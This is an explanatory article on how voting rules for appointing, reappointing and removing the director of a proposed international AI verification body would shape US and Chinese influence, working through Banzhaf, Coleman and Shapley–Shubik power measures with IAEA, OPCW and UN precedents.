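# Measuring United States and Chinese voting power over the director of an AI verification body

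## Why the voting rule for the director matters

An AI verification body would be an international organisation that checks whether states keep their agreements on artificial intelligence, such as limits on the size of the AI systems they train or requirements to test systems before release. Each state will want some assurance that the others are complying, and few will take a rival's word for it. Nuclear and chemical weapons agreements rely on standing inspectorates, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). As of December 2026, AI has no such body. If states created one, they would have to appoint a director, and the voting rule for that appointment would largely determine how easily the United States or China could block a candidate, install one, or remove a sitting director. Mathematicians and political scientists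 have studied this kind of influence, called voting power, since the 1940s.

### What the body would do and what its director would decide

Each member state would probably start by declaring its large computing sites, the chips in them and perhaps its biggest training runs. Inspectors would then check these declarations by visiting sites, counting chips, and reading logs and electricity records. If the declarations did not match what the inspectors found, the body would report a possible breach to the member states.

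How inspectors would do much of this is still an open research question. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn broad goals for AI governance into "concrete, checkable claims". They discuss three complementary approaches, namely oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They say that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and engagement with authorities and companies. A treaty written before the methods have settled would have to leave more to the director's judgement.

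That judgement would cover which site to visit next, whom to send, and how to interpret an ambiguous result. For example, a data centre might draw a third more electricity than its declared chips should need, either because its cooling system is inefficient or because it has a hall of undeclared chips. The director could privately ask the government concerned, send a second team, or write to every member state. Each would have different consequences for the state under suspicion. At the IAEA, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the agency's Board of Governors. Under a similar arrangement for AI, inspectors' findings would reach governments through the director.

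The United States and China would have more at stake in the choice of director than anyone else. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from the United Nations' scientific panel on AI that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. Inspectors who went where the computing power is would therefore spend most of their time in those two countries. Each government would worry that inspectors might learn its commercial and military secrets, and that the director might be strict with it and lenient with the other.

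Governments already care who holds posts of this kind. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* gives a domestic example from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has most of the US government's expertise in testing advanced AI models. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the centre's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job, over his earlier work at the AI company Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluation reports. An earlier, international example is the OPCW, whose member states voted out their director-general, José Bustani, in April 2002 after a campaign led by the United States.

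The value of controlling the director's appointment depends on the powers that the treaty gives the director. If the treaty required a council of member states to approve every inspection, the director would have little left to decide, and control of the appointment would matter less. Measures of voting power capture only how easily a state can win or block the vote, so they don't account for differences in the director's powers.

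### Where things stood in December 2026

The United States and China are far from founding an inspectorate. Their officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society, the Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, dates the restart to President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to open a new intergovernmental dialogue.

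On 20 September, in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented the idea as a communication channel, not a treaty, and that the American side kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) lists a bilateral channel for AI incidents among the results of Xi's state visit to Washington of 23–25 September, along with a China–US AI Dialogue whose next exchange is due in November.

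EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that it had not been publicly specified who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, or what either side should do after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). On 20 November, Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*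 (2026) reported his remarks and said the leaders would next meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

None of these steps amounts to verification. An alert channel relies on a government choosing to report its own incident, while inspectors are meant to catch what it would rather not report. The wider international bodies do not provide verification either. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is a forum for discussion, and the UN's scientific panel writes reports and declined to recommend policies. Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, but Tanner and colleagues report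 that Chinese officials frame it as a platform for cooperation on innovation.

Asia Society expects the US–China process to take at least one to two years and to produce a layered set of expert channels and narrow confidence-building measures rather than a single arms-control treaty. A vote on a director is therefore not imminent. The voting rules are still worth studying now because founding members write them before anyone knows who the candidates will be, and states seldom find them easy to change later.

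### Stopping, installing and removing a director

A state may want to block an appointment, install its own candidate, or remove a sitting director. These aims need different amounts of support, and a rule that makes one easier can make another harder.

Blocking an appointment is usually easier than installing a candidate. To use its blocking power, a state only has to hold back enough votes to keep the candidate below the required number, and it need not agree with its allies on who should have the job instead. Capture power, the ability to install a candidate, requires gathering all the votes that the rule demands behind one name. Under demanding rules, a large state normally has a great deal of blocking power and very little capture power.

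If a vote to appoint a director fails, the post stays empty or a caretaker fills it, whereas if a vote to remove a director fails, the director stays. So if a demanding appointment rule also governs removal, it protects the director once in office. A state that is happy with the sitting director wants enough votes to block removal, and its rival wants the removal rule to be as easy as possible to meet. If directors serve fixed terms and need a new vote to continue, a rival without enough votes to remove a director may be able to wait for the term to end and then block the renewal.

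### The basic terms, in a committee of three

Suppose a committee of three states, A, B and C, with 3, 2 and 1 votes, must vote yes or no on a single candidate. A voting game is a list of voters together with a rule that determines which groups of them can pass a proposal. A coalition is any group of voters, even a group of one. The quota is the number of votes needed to pass a proposal, and a winning coalition is one with enough votes to meet it.

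If the quota is 4, a simple majority of the six votes, the winning coalitions are A and B with 5 votes, A and C with 4, and all three states together. B and C lose with only 3 votes, and no state can win alone.

A voter has a swing in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that voter. When only A and B vote yes, both have a swing, and the same is true of A and C. When all three vote yes, only A has a swing, because either B or C could leave and the other two would still win. A therefore has three swings and B and C have one each, so B has the same power as C despite having twice as many votes.

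Raising the quota changes the picture, though nobody's votes change:

| Quota | Winning coalitions | Swings of A (3 votes) | Swings of B (2 votes) | Swings of C (1 vote) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A+B, A+C, A+B+C | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | A+B, A+B+C | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | A+B+C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A has half the votes in every row, but its share of all the swings falls from three fifths at a quota of 4 to a half at 5 and a third at 6. At a quota of 5, B has the same share as A, and C's vote never changes the result.

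A voter has a veto if no coalition can win without it. A has a veto at all three quotas, B gains one at 5, and every voter has one at 6, where the rule is unanimity. A veto lets a voter block a candidate but not elect one. With a quota of 4, A can block any candidate, but it needs B or C to elect its own. Because either is enough, A has some room to bargain, and B and C can stop A's candidate only if both refuse.

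In the extreme case, A gets a fourth vote and the quota stays at 4. A can now win alone, and B and C cannot win without A. A voter in this position is called a dictator. B and C have no swings, even though they together hold three of the seven votes.

### Votes without power: Luxembourg

The best-known real case of a voter in C's position is Luxembourg, which had a vote in the European Economic Community's Council of Ministers from 1958 to 1972 but no influence on the outcome. Petróczy (2026) describes the case in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, citing 1976 work by Steven Brams and Paul Affuso.

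The Treaty of Rome gave France, West Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, for a total of seventeen. A proposal needed twelve to pass. Luxembourg held about 6 percent of the votes but could never decide the outcome. Its vote could have been decisive only if the other states voting yes had exactly eleven votes between them, which was impossible because each of those states had an even number. For example, if France, West Germany and the Netherlands voted yes, they had ten votes and needed two more, which Belgium could provide but Luxembourg could not.

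The claim holds only for proposals from the European Commission, the Community's executive. When the Council took a weighted vote without a Commission proposal, the treaty also required yes votes from at least four members, so Luxembourg's single vote could matter if the three large states needed a fourth. Luxembourg could also veto any decision for which the treaty required unanimity.

When Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, the members reset the voting weights. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell to about 3 percent, or two votes out of 58. But its power rose, because its votes could now complete a majority. The quota was 41, and the four largest states had ten votes each, so together they were one vote short.

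A large voter can also have more power than its share of the votes suggests. Petróczy gives an example where one voter holds 20 percent of the votes, fifty small voters split the rest equally, and half the votes are enough to pass. The large voter has nearly 48 percent of all the swings. With 300 small voters instead of fifty, it has more than 99 percent, because the small voters tend to split about evenly when every coalition counts equally, which leaves the large voter to decide the result. It is doubtful that real states would split this way. Drawing on a study of the International Monetary Fund's 191 members, Petróczy advises negotiators who bargain over voting weights to pay attention to the quota as well.

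## Turning appointment and removal clauses into voting games

A treaty's clause on appointing a director is often a single sentence. Under Article 97 of the UN Charter, quoted in NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The Process for Selecting the Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2025), the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General "upon the recommendation of the Security Council". The sentence doesn't specify how many votes a candidate needs or what happens if nobody gets them. An analyst has to look for both in the articles on each organ's voting and in its rules of procedure, which sometimes omit them too.

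### What to look for in a clause

Turning a clause into a voting game means answering five questions:

1. Who votes? The clause gives the organ. Its size is usually in another article, and some members may have lost their vote.
2. What are they voting on? It may be one name, yes or no, or a ballot among several candidates. A voting game describes only the yes-or-no kind.
3. What share of the votes does a proposal need?
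4. A share of what? The base may be all members, the members present, or the votes cast for and against.
5. What happens if the proposal fails?

The winning coalitions are determined by who can vote, the share of votes required, and the total that share is measured against. What happens if a vote fails does not affect this calculation, but an analyst needs to know it to tell who gains from a blocked vote.

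The base needs the most care because it determines how abstentions and absences count. Suppose an organ of *n* members has a two-thirds rule, with *Y* votes in favour and *N* against. If the base is all members, the proposal passes when *Y* ≥ 2*n*/3, so abstaining or being absent has the same effect as voting no. If the base is the votes cast, *Y* must be at least two-thirds of *Y* + *N*, which simplifies to *Y* ≥ 2*N*. If the base is the members present, abstaining has the same effect as voting no, but being absent does not.

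A voting game allows only yes and no votes. This suits an all-members rule, where an abstention has the same effect as a no. Under a votes-cast rule, the game is accurate only if every member votes, so an analyst who expects abstentions has to remove the abstaining states and recompute the quota. Where a treaty requires two organs to agree, a winning coalition must meet the quota in each, and a state with a seat in both counts towards both quotas.

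Appointment, reappointment and removal are separate games, even where one clause covers two of them. The voters and the quota may differ between games, and a failed vote has a different result in each. The same procedure works for draft AI agreements, such as the one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### What happens when the vote fails

The United Nations has so far failed to appoint its next Secretary-General. António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor needs nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and no veto from its five permanent members, according to The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026). In the tenth secret straw poll, on 30 November, the frontrunner, Rebeca Grynspan, had eleven votes in favour and four against. Two of the four came from permanent members, according to ABC News' *UN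 still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general as Dec. 31 deadline nears* (2026), so she could not win despite having two votes more than the quota.

The UN Charter has no provision for a vacancy. Officials have discussed extending Guterres's term or naming an interim replacement. Daniel Safran-Hon, a former UN official, told Reuters that if neither happens, nobody would be able to make senior appointments or handle the budget.

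Each of these outcomes would suit different governments. If Guterres stayed on, states content with him would lose little by blocking every successor. A caretaker would suit whichever states liked the caretaker, and an empty post would suit a government that wanted a weaker UN. A vacancy can also prompt states to try to change the post itself. When Dag Hammarskjöld died in office in 1961, the Soviet Union proposed replacing the Secretary-General with a "troika" representing the Western, Communist and non-aligned blocs. The proposal found too little support, and U Thant became acting Secretary-General for the rest of Hammarskjöld's term, as The Global Observatory's *Avoiding Deadlock in the Selection of a New UN Secretary-General* (2026) recounts. A written default would leave less to bargain over. 1 for 8 Billion's *New report explains contingency for a Secretary-General leaving office early*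 describes one proposal, in which the deputy would take over automatically while states run a full selection.

For an AI verification body the default could matter more, because inspections might depend on it. If the United States and China each had a veto in every vote about the director, China could hold out before the first appointment for a candidate it expected to be lenient. If inspections could not begin without a director, China might lose little by waiting, and the United States would be under pressure to accept that candidate. If a deputy with full powers took over at once, China would gain nothing by holding out unless it preferred the deputy.

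Suppose the director publishes a damaging report on a Chinese data centre. China proposes removal, the United States votes no, and the director stays. But when the term ends, China can block reappointment, and the United States cannot override it. The American veto protects the director from China during the term, but because it also applies to reappointment, it gives the director a reason to go easy on American companies as the term runs out. Neither government has to use its veto to influence the director, who knows from the first day that both will vote on renewal.

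Giving the United States and China vetoes over removal would also protect an incompetent or corrupt director whom either government found useful. A director who kept the job because of one state's vote might feel obliged to that state. With a high quota and no vetoes, blocking removal would take more states, though a large enough bloc could still do it alone.

Treaty drafters can change these incentives without changing the quota. A single, non-renewable term prevents states from threatening to block the director's reappointment, but keeps the protection against removal. If a clause keeps the director in office until a successor arrives, a state with a veto over appointments can extend the director's tenure by blocking every replacement.

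### The clauses of the two inspectorates

The IAEA and the OPCW both involve a smaller council and a full conference of members in the appointment. Their rules otherwise differ a good deal:

| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller organ | Board of Governors, 35 members, appoints | Executive Council, 41 members, recommends |
| Quota there | Two-thirds of votes cast (24 if all vote) | Two-thirds of all members (always 28) |
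| Full conference | General Conference approves | Conference of the States Parties appoints |
| Quota there | More than half of votes cast | Consensus or, failing that, two-thirds of votes cast |
| Term | Four years, no limit on renewal | Four years, renewable once |
| Removal clause | None | None |

The IAEA's quota for appointing a Director General comes from the Board of Governors' rules, not the Statute of the IAEA. Under the Statute, the Board's ordinary decisions take a simple majority of those present and voting, but the Statute lets the Board add questions to a list that requires two-thirds, and the Board has added this appointment. Rule 36 of the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, in the text as amended up to 1989, requires two-thirds of the members present and voting, and Rule 38 excludes abstentions from that count. If all 35 governors vote, a candidate needs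 24 votes, and 12 votes against are enough to block. With five abstentions, 20 votes elect and 11 block. The quorum is 24 governors, so if only 24 attended and all voted, 16 could appoint a director.

The candidate then goes to the General Conference. The Statute requires a two-thirds majority there for three other kinds of decision, so approval takes a simple majority of votes cast unless the Conference decides otherwise. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) puts the agency's membership at 178. If all of them voted, a winning coalition would need at least 24 Board members and at least 90 members in total. Opponents would need 89 votes to block a candidate in the Conference, but only twelve on the Board.

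The Statute's article on the Director General does not provide for a vacancy either, but the agency has handled one. When Yukiya Amano died in July 2019, Cornel Feruta became Acting Director General within days and served for a little over four months. Rafael Grossi took office on 3 December, the day after the General Conference approved his appointment, according to a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2021).

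Reappointment at the IAEA follows the appointment clause. The Board reappointed Amano by acclamation in March 2013 and then asked the Conference to approve under the same Article VII, as the IAEA's *Approval of the Appointment of the Director General* (2013) records. Directors have no term limit, and Sigvard Eklund served for twenty years and Hans Blix for sixteen, according to the IAEA (2005). At each renewal, however, twelve governors can end a director's tenure if they force a vote.

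The rules for removal are less clear than those for appointment. The Statute puts the Director General under the Board's "authority" and "control", but neither its articles on the Board, the Conference and the staff nor the Board's voting rules mention dismissing one. Under Rule 37 of the IAEA Board's rules, decisions not on the two-thirds list take a simple majority of votes cast. If this default covers dismissal, 18 governors could dismiss a director whom 24 had to appoint. The director's lawyers could argue that undoing an appointment takes the same votes as making one, including the Conference's approval, or that a fixed term leaves no power of dismissal. The Board could add removal to the two-thirds list, but that decision takes only a simple majority, so 18 governors who wanted the director out could vote it down. A quota of 18 therefore looks more realistic, but an analyst should still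 compute the game at both quotas and report that the text doesn't settle which one applies.

The OPCW's clause has the same form as the UN Charter's. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII*, the Conference appoints the Director-General on the Executive Council's recommendation. The Council decides matters of substance by two-thirds of all 41 members, so a recommendation takes 28 votes however many members attend. Fourteen members can therefore block it by abstaining or staying away. If the Conference has no consensus, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours and tries to reach one, after which two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. That would take 129 votes if all 193 members voted, but only 67 if 100 did.

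The Council has generally worked by consensus, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council*. The 28-vote threshold still matters because governments negotiating a consensus know what would happen if they failed to reach one.

The voters at the OPCW can change between one appointment and the next. The Conference elects the Council by region for two-year terms, and no state has a permanent seat. Russia lost its seat in 2023 for the first time, according to FDD's *For Russia, a Year of Setbacks at the OPCW* (2024), and a state without a seat has no vote on the recommendation. States can also lose their voting rights. Syria regained its rights only in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026), and under the convention a member whose arrears reach two full years of contributions normally has no vote. The Council's quota is a share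 of all its members, so if one of them cannot vote, a recommendation still needs 28 votes, now out of a possible 40. Read literally, the rule gives that member's missing vote the same effect as a vote against, whereas the Conference leaves the member out of the count.

Article VIII allows one renewal but gives no separate procedure for it, so the director presumably needs both votes again. A director in a second term cannot be renewed again, so a state that dislikes the director can only wait for the term to end or try removal.

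The article has no removal clause, but the Conference dismissed José Bustani in 2002 in a vote with many abstentions. Bustani complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organisation, arguing that the contract gave the OPCW no right to end it early. *Casenote*, an article on the case, reports that the tribunal set the dismissal aside. If the Conference can act alone, as it did in 2002, removal requires the approval of only one body, while appointment requires the approval of two. Fourteen Council members who together could have blocked the director's appointment might then be unable to block the dismissal.

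### A fifteen-seat example council

An analyst can compare voting rules by applying them to an example council of fifteen seats. Each seat has one vote unless a rule gives the members different weights. The United States and four partners hold five seats, China and three partners hold four, and six states belong to neither side.

The council's fifteen voters can form 2¹⁵ = 32,768 coalitions, counting the empty one, which is few enough for a short program to check them all. To reach a majority of eight, the US side needs three non-aligned states and the Chinese side needs four. If the quota is two-thirds of all members, or ten votes, the US side needs five of the six non-aligned states and the Chinese side needs all six. The two sides together have nine votes, one short of that quota. The example gives the US side one more seat than the Chinese side to show how far a small advantage in seats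 carries over into power under different rules.

None of this is a forecast. The seven partners are unnamed because it would take evidence to say whether a given state would side with Washington or Beijing on a choice of director. A real council might well be larger, and its members would fight over the seats. Wasil and colleagues point out that existing bodies try to balance technical capability against geography. By their count, the IAEA's Board has 13 seats for states with advanced nuclear technology and 22 that the General Conference fills by election. An AI treaty that followed this pattern would have to define advanced AI, and the number of seats each side held would depend on that definition and on every later election.

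The model is therefore better for comparing rules than for predicting votes. It can show how much harder blocking becomes when the quota falls from ten to eight with the seats held fixed, but not how likely China is to block anyone.

### Two common mistakes

The organisations themselves mix up two-thirds of the members with two-thirds of the votes cast. In a notice on the 2009 contest between Amano and South Africa's Abdul Samad Minty, the IAEA stated that a candidate needed two-thirds of the "35-member" Board. Taken literally, that means 24 votes at every meeting, but Rule 36 requires 24 only if nobody abstains or stays away.

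In the example council, the choice between requiring two-thirds of all members and two-thirds of votes cast can decide who becomes director. Suppose the US side's five members and three non-aligned states vote for a candidate, the Chinese side's four vote against, and the other three non-aligned states abstain. The candidate loses under the all-members rule, with eight votes out of the ten needed, but wins under the votes-cast rule, because eight is exactly two-thirds of twelve. Under the all-members rule, the Chinese side can block a candidate if any two other states abstain. Under the votes-cast rule, two abstentions are not enough if everyone else votes yes, because nine votes to four is more than two-thirds. At least one of the two states has to vote no, and the United States will see that vote if the ballot is open.

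The other mistake is to ignore who nominates. A voting game begins only once there is a candidate to vote on, so counting swings misses a state's power to keep a rival's candidate off the ballot. Founding texts tend to contain little about nominations. The IAEA's Statute has no nomination procedure, and the Board's general rule for elections is "There shall be no nominations". Japan and South Africa nevertheless nominated Amano and Minty, under a process that the Board had announced only in October 2008. According to an IAEA record, the Philippine governor had complained to the Board in the early 1990s that the lack of a rule on appointments had helped produce a line of directors from a single region, two of them from the same country.

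Rule 48 of the OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Executive Council* (1997) repeats the convention's sentence about the council recommending a Director-General and adds no procedure for finding candidates. According to TASS, Russia called in 2018 for clear regulations on electing the Director-General, with fair geographical rotation and a commission from all the regional groups to oversee the process. Where a council recommends one name and the full conference can only accept or refuse it, the recommendation is a kind of nomination, and the two stages need separate analysis.

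Suppose only the United States and China could nominate candidates in the example council. The six non-aligned states would keep their votes and swings. They could reject every nominee, but they could not elect a candidate whom neither government was willing to nominate.

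## Computing the measures step by step

Every measure of voting power starts from the list of winning coalitions, and most then count swings. These divide the swings by different numbers, so they measure different things. With three voters, a reader can work out all the measures by hand.

Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and the quota is 51. A and B win with 99 votes, A and C win with 51, and all three win with 100. B and C fall one vote short. These are the same winning coalitions as in the earlier committee with 3, 2 and 1 votes and a quota of 4. A therefore has three swings again, and B and C have one each, even though B now has almost as many votes as A.

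In the formulas below, *n* is the number of voters, so there are 2ⁿ coalitions, including the empty one. *W* is the number of winning coalitions, and *s* is the number of swings for the voter being measured. In this example, *n* = 3, 2ⁿ = 8 and *W* = 3.

### Penrose, Banzhaf and the count of swings

The British psychiatrist and mathematician Lionel Penrose published the first systematic measure in 1946, with the newly founded United Nations in mind. Penrose began with how often a voter gets its way. If all three states vote by tossing a coin, the result matches A's vote in seven of the eight possible cases, and B's and C's in five each. But even a voter with no influence, like Luxembourg before 1973, gets its way half the time by luck. Doubling the success rate and subtracting one removes the luck, which leaves 3/4 for A and 1/4 each for B and C. The result equals the probability that the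 voter's own choice decides the outcome:

raw Banzhaf measure = *s* / 2ⁿ⁻¹

Penrose's name is missing from the measure because few people noticed the work. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace how several scholars reinvented it. One was John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who in 1965 was criticising weighted voting as a way to give citizens equal votes. Banzhaf wanted to know how much more power one legislator had than another, so a count of swings was enough. Later users turned that count into a share:

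Banzhaf index = *s* / (the swings of all voters added together)

The three states have five swings between them, so A's index is 60 percent and B and C have 20 percent each.

The share is easy to read, but it doesn't measure how much power the members have in total. In a committee of three equal members, each has a third of the swings under both majority rule and unanimity, but the raw measure is 1/2 under majority rule and 1/4 under unanimity, as Felsenthal and Machover (2003) point out in *A Priori Voting Power*. The share and the raw measure can also move in opposite directions. Suppose three members with one vote each must all agree, while a fourth has no vote. If the fourth member gets a vote and the quota stays at three, the first member's raw measure rises from 1/4 to 3/8, but its share falls from 1/3 to 1/4. An analyst should therefore use the Banzhaf index to compare states under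 one rule, and the raw measure or Coleman's measures to compare rules.

### Coleman's powers to act, prevent and initiate

The sociologist James Coleman, apparently unaware of Banzhaf's work, separated stopping a decision from bringing one about. Coleman's paper is usually dated 1971, though the RAND Corporation had issued a version three years earlier. It defines one measure for the whole body and two for each voter:

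power to act = *W* / 2ⁿ

power to prevent action = *s* / *W*

power to initiate action = *s* / (2ⁿ − *W*)

The power to act is the share of all possible coalitions that win, which is 3/8 in the committee of three. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, found that the UN Security Council's founding rules had left it almost unable to act and that enlarging it reduced its power to act slightly further. Counting the coalitions directly, with abstentions treated as votes against, gives the same result. The original council of eleven needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members, so 57 of 2,048 coalitions (2.8 percent) could win. The present council of fifteen needs nine, again including all five permanent members, so 848 of 32,768 (2.6 percent) can win.

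Blocking power measures a state's ability to prevent action. Of all the ways a candidate could be elected, it is the share in which the state could have stopped the election by changing its vote. A's blocking power is 3/3, or 100 percent, because A has a veto. B and C have 33 percent each.

Capture power, the power to initiate action, measures how often a state could have changed the result in cases where the candidate loses. The committee has five losing coalitions: the empty one, each state alone, and B with C. A can turn three of them into winning coalitions, and B and C can each turn one, so their capture power is 60, 20 and 20 percent. These figures match the Banzhaf shares only because the number of losing coalitions equals the number of swings, which is also five. Losing coalitions that already contain the state being measured lower its score, because it has no more votes to add to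 them.

Within a single rule, blocking power, capture power and the Banzhaf index all rank the voters in the same order, because each divides a voter's swings by a number common to every voter. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004), in *Voting in the European Union*, call blocking and initiating "two sides of the same coin" for this reason. Comparisons between rules depend on the measure. A higher quota leaves fewer winning coalitions, so each swing adds more to blocking power and less to capture power. The raw Banzhaf measure is the harmonic mean of the two, so it does not show this difference, which an analyst needs to know when studying a contest over a director.

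### Shapley and Shubik's orderings

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed another approach in 1954, drawn from game theory. In their model, states declare their support for a candidate one at a time, and the state that brings the total up to the quota is pivotal. A state's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orderings in which it is pivotal.

Three states can be ordered in six ways. B is pivotal in ABC and C is pivotal in ACB, because A's 50 votes are one short of the quota. A is pivotal in the other four orderings, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. A's index is therefore 4/6, or 67 percent, and B and C each have an index of 1/6, or 17 percent.

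Listing orderings soon becomes hopeless, because fifteen states have more than a trillion. A formula gets the same answer from coalitions. For each losing coalition of *t* other voters that the state could turn into a winner, add

*t*! × (*n* − *t* − 1)! / *n*!

where *t*! means *t* × (*t* − 1) × … × 1, and 0! is 1. The first factor counts the orders in which the *t* voters could have come before the state, and the second counts the orders in which the rest could come after it. A can complete B alone and C alone, which add 1/6 each, and B with C, which adds 2/6. The total is again 4/6.

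### The example council under a two-thirds rule

In the example council, fifteen states have one vote each, the quota is ten and every state votes on its own. Any group of ten or more states is a winning coalition. Fifteen states can form 3,003 groups of ten, 1,365 of eleven, 455 of twelve, 105 of thirteen, 15 of fourteen and one of all fifteen. These add up to 4,944 winning coalitions out of 32,768 possible coalitions, so the council's power to act is 15.1 percent.

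A state has a swing when exactly nine of the other fourteen vote yes. There are 2,002 ways to choose nine states from fourteen, so every state has 2,002 swings. Blocking power is 2,002/4,944, or 40.5 percent. The council has 32,768 − 4,944 = 27,824 losing coalitions, so capture power is 2,002/27,824, or 7.2 percent.

| Measure | A (50 votes) | B or C (49 or 1) | One state in the example council |
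|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Banzhaf measure | 75% | 25% | 12.2% |
| Banzhaf index | 60% | 20% | 6.7% |
| Blocking power | 100% | 33% | 40.5% |
| Capture power | 60% | 20% | 7.2% |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 67% | 17% | 6.7% |

The United States, acting alone, is thus nearly six times as good at stopping a director as at installing one, and so is every other member. The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices don't show this difference, because both give each state a share of one fifteenth at any quota when the members are identical. The two indices' shares can differ only if some voters are larger than others, either because votes are weighted or because states form blocs.

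### Coin tosses or a shared leaning

Each index corresponds to a model of how states vote. Philip Straffin set out both models in 1977, and *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (Petróczy and Csató, 2026) summarises them. In the first, each state votes yes or no independently with even odds, so all coalitions are equally likely. A state's chance of being decisive is then its raw Banzhaf measure. In the second, a proposal's appeal, which is the same for all states, is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each state votes yes with that probability. A state's chance of being decisive is then its Shapley–Shubik index.

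In the example council, the coin-toss model makes a candidate's support cluster around seven or eight votes. The shared-leaning model makes every total from zero to fifteen equally likely. Six of those sixteen totals elect the candidate, so the power to act rises from 15.1 to 37.5 percent. Under the same model, Coleman's measure of blocking power drops from 40.5 to 11.1 percent and his measure of capture power from 7.2 to 4.0 percent, because lopsided votes are more common and a single state could rarely have changed the result. The 40.5 percent figure therefore depends on the assumption that states vote independently.

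In a vote on a director, a shared leaning is plausible for most members, because some candidates impress nearly everyone and others nearly no one. It is much less plausible for the United States and China. If Washington's enthusiasm for a candidate makes Beijing suspicious, their votes will tend to go opposite ways. Neither model allows for this, but the coin-toss model at least does not assume that the two rivals lean the same way.

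Felsenthal and Machover defend coin tosses on different grounds. They want to isolate the power that comes from the rule itself, so an analyst has to set aside whatever is known about the voters. They object that Straffin's second model in effect turns the voters into "identical clones", which is already a claim about how they behave. Coleman similarly said that an analysis of power under the rules gives no basis for predicting behaviour, although it can be one input to a prediction.

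### Influence over a decision, or a share in a prize

The two indices also rest on different ideas of what voters want. Felsenthal and Machover distinguish "I-power", a voter's influence over whether a proposal passes, from "P-power", a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide. Penrose, Banzhaf and Coleman were measuring influence, while Shapley and Shubik started from games in which a winning coalition receives a payoff and bargains over how to split it.

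The choice of a director mostly concerns influence. The director's inspectors will visit American and Chinese data centres however the two governments voted, and the consequences apply even to states that opposed the director. A lenient director might suit a dozen governments at once, and one government's benefit would not reduce another's, so there is no fixed sum to divide.

Coleman, however, allowed an exception for party conventions that nominate a candidate, because the winner has "spoils" to hand out to supporting delegations. A director might also have spoils, such as deputy posts, senior inspectors' jobs or the location of a regional office, and a candidate could promise these in return for votes. A small non-aligned state could care more about getting a deputy's post than about who becomes director.

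This makes the prize model relevant, but probably not the main one. The model depends on enforceable bargains, but in a secret ballot nobody can check whether a state voted as it promised. Felsenthal and Machover conclude that P-power does not apply to secret voting. The jobs are also worth little to the United States or China compared with what inspectors might find.

A better argument for Shapley–Shubik concerns the negotiations before the vote. Napel (2017) notes in *Voting Power* that treating votes as coin tosses suits a take-it-or-leave-it proposal from outside, but real proposals often change as supporters sign up. The most enthusiastic states join first. The last state needed is the least keen supporter, so the others have to win it over with concessions, which gives it more influence than the rest. Governments looking for a compromise director might well behave this way.

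Napel also describes a version without bargaining over spoils. It assumes that candidates can be placed on a line from the most lenient inspector to the strictest, and that each state has a favourite point on it. Under simple majority rule, the candidate preferred by the median state beats any other. If all orderings of the states along the line are equally likely, a state's Shapley–Shubik index is its chance of being the median state. The argument is weaker for the two-thirds quota that both existing inspectorates use, because there can then be several candidates that no other candidate can defeat.

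For the formal yes-or-no vote, Coleman's two powers are the best main measures because they measure what Washington and Beijing would want to know. The Shapley–Shubik index is also worth computing when voters differ in size. If its results differ greatly from Coleman's, the conclusion depends on assumptions about how states behave as well as on the treaty.

### When one voter is much larger than the rest

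The indices disagree most when there is one large voter and many small ones. In Petróczy's example, a voter with 20 percent of the votes, alongside 300 small voters, scores 99.9 percent on the Banzhaf index but 25 percent on Shapley–Shubik.

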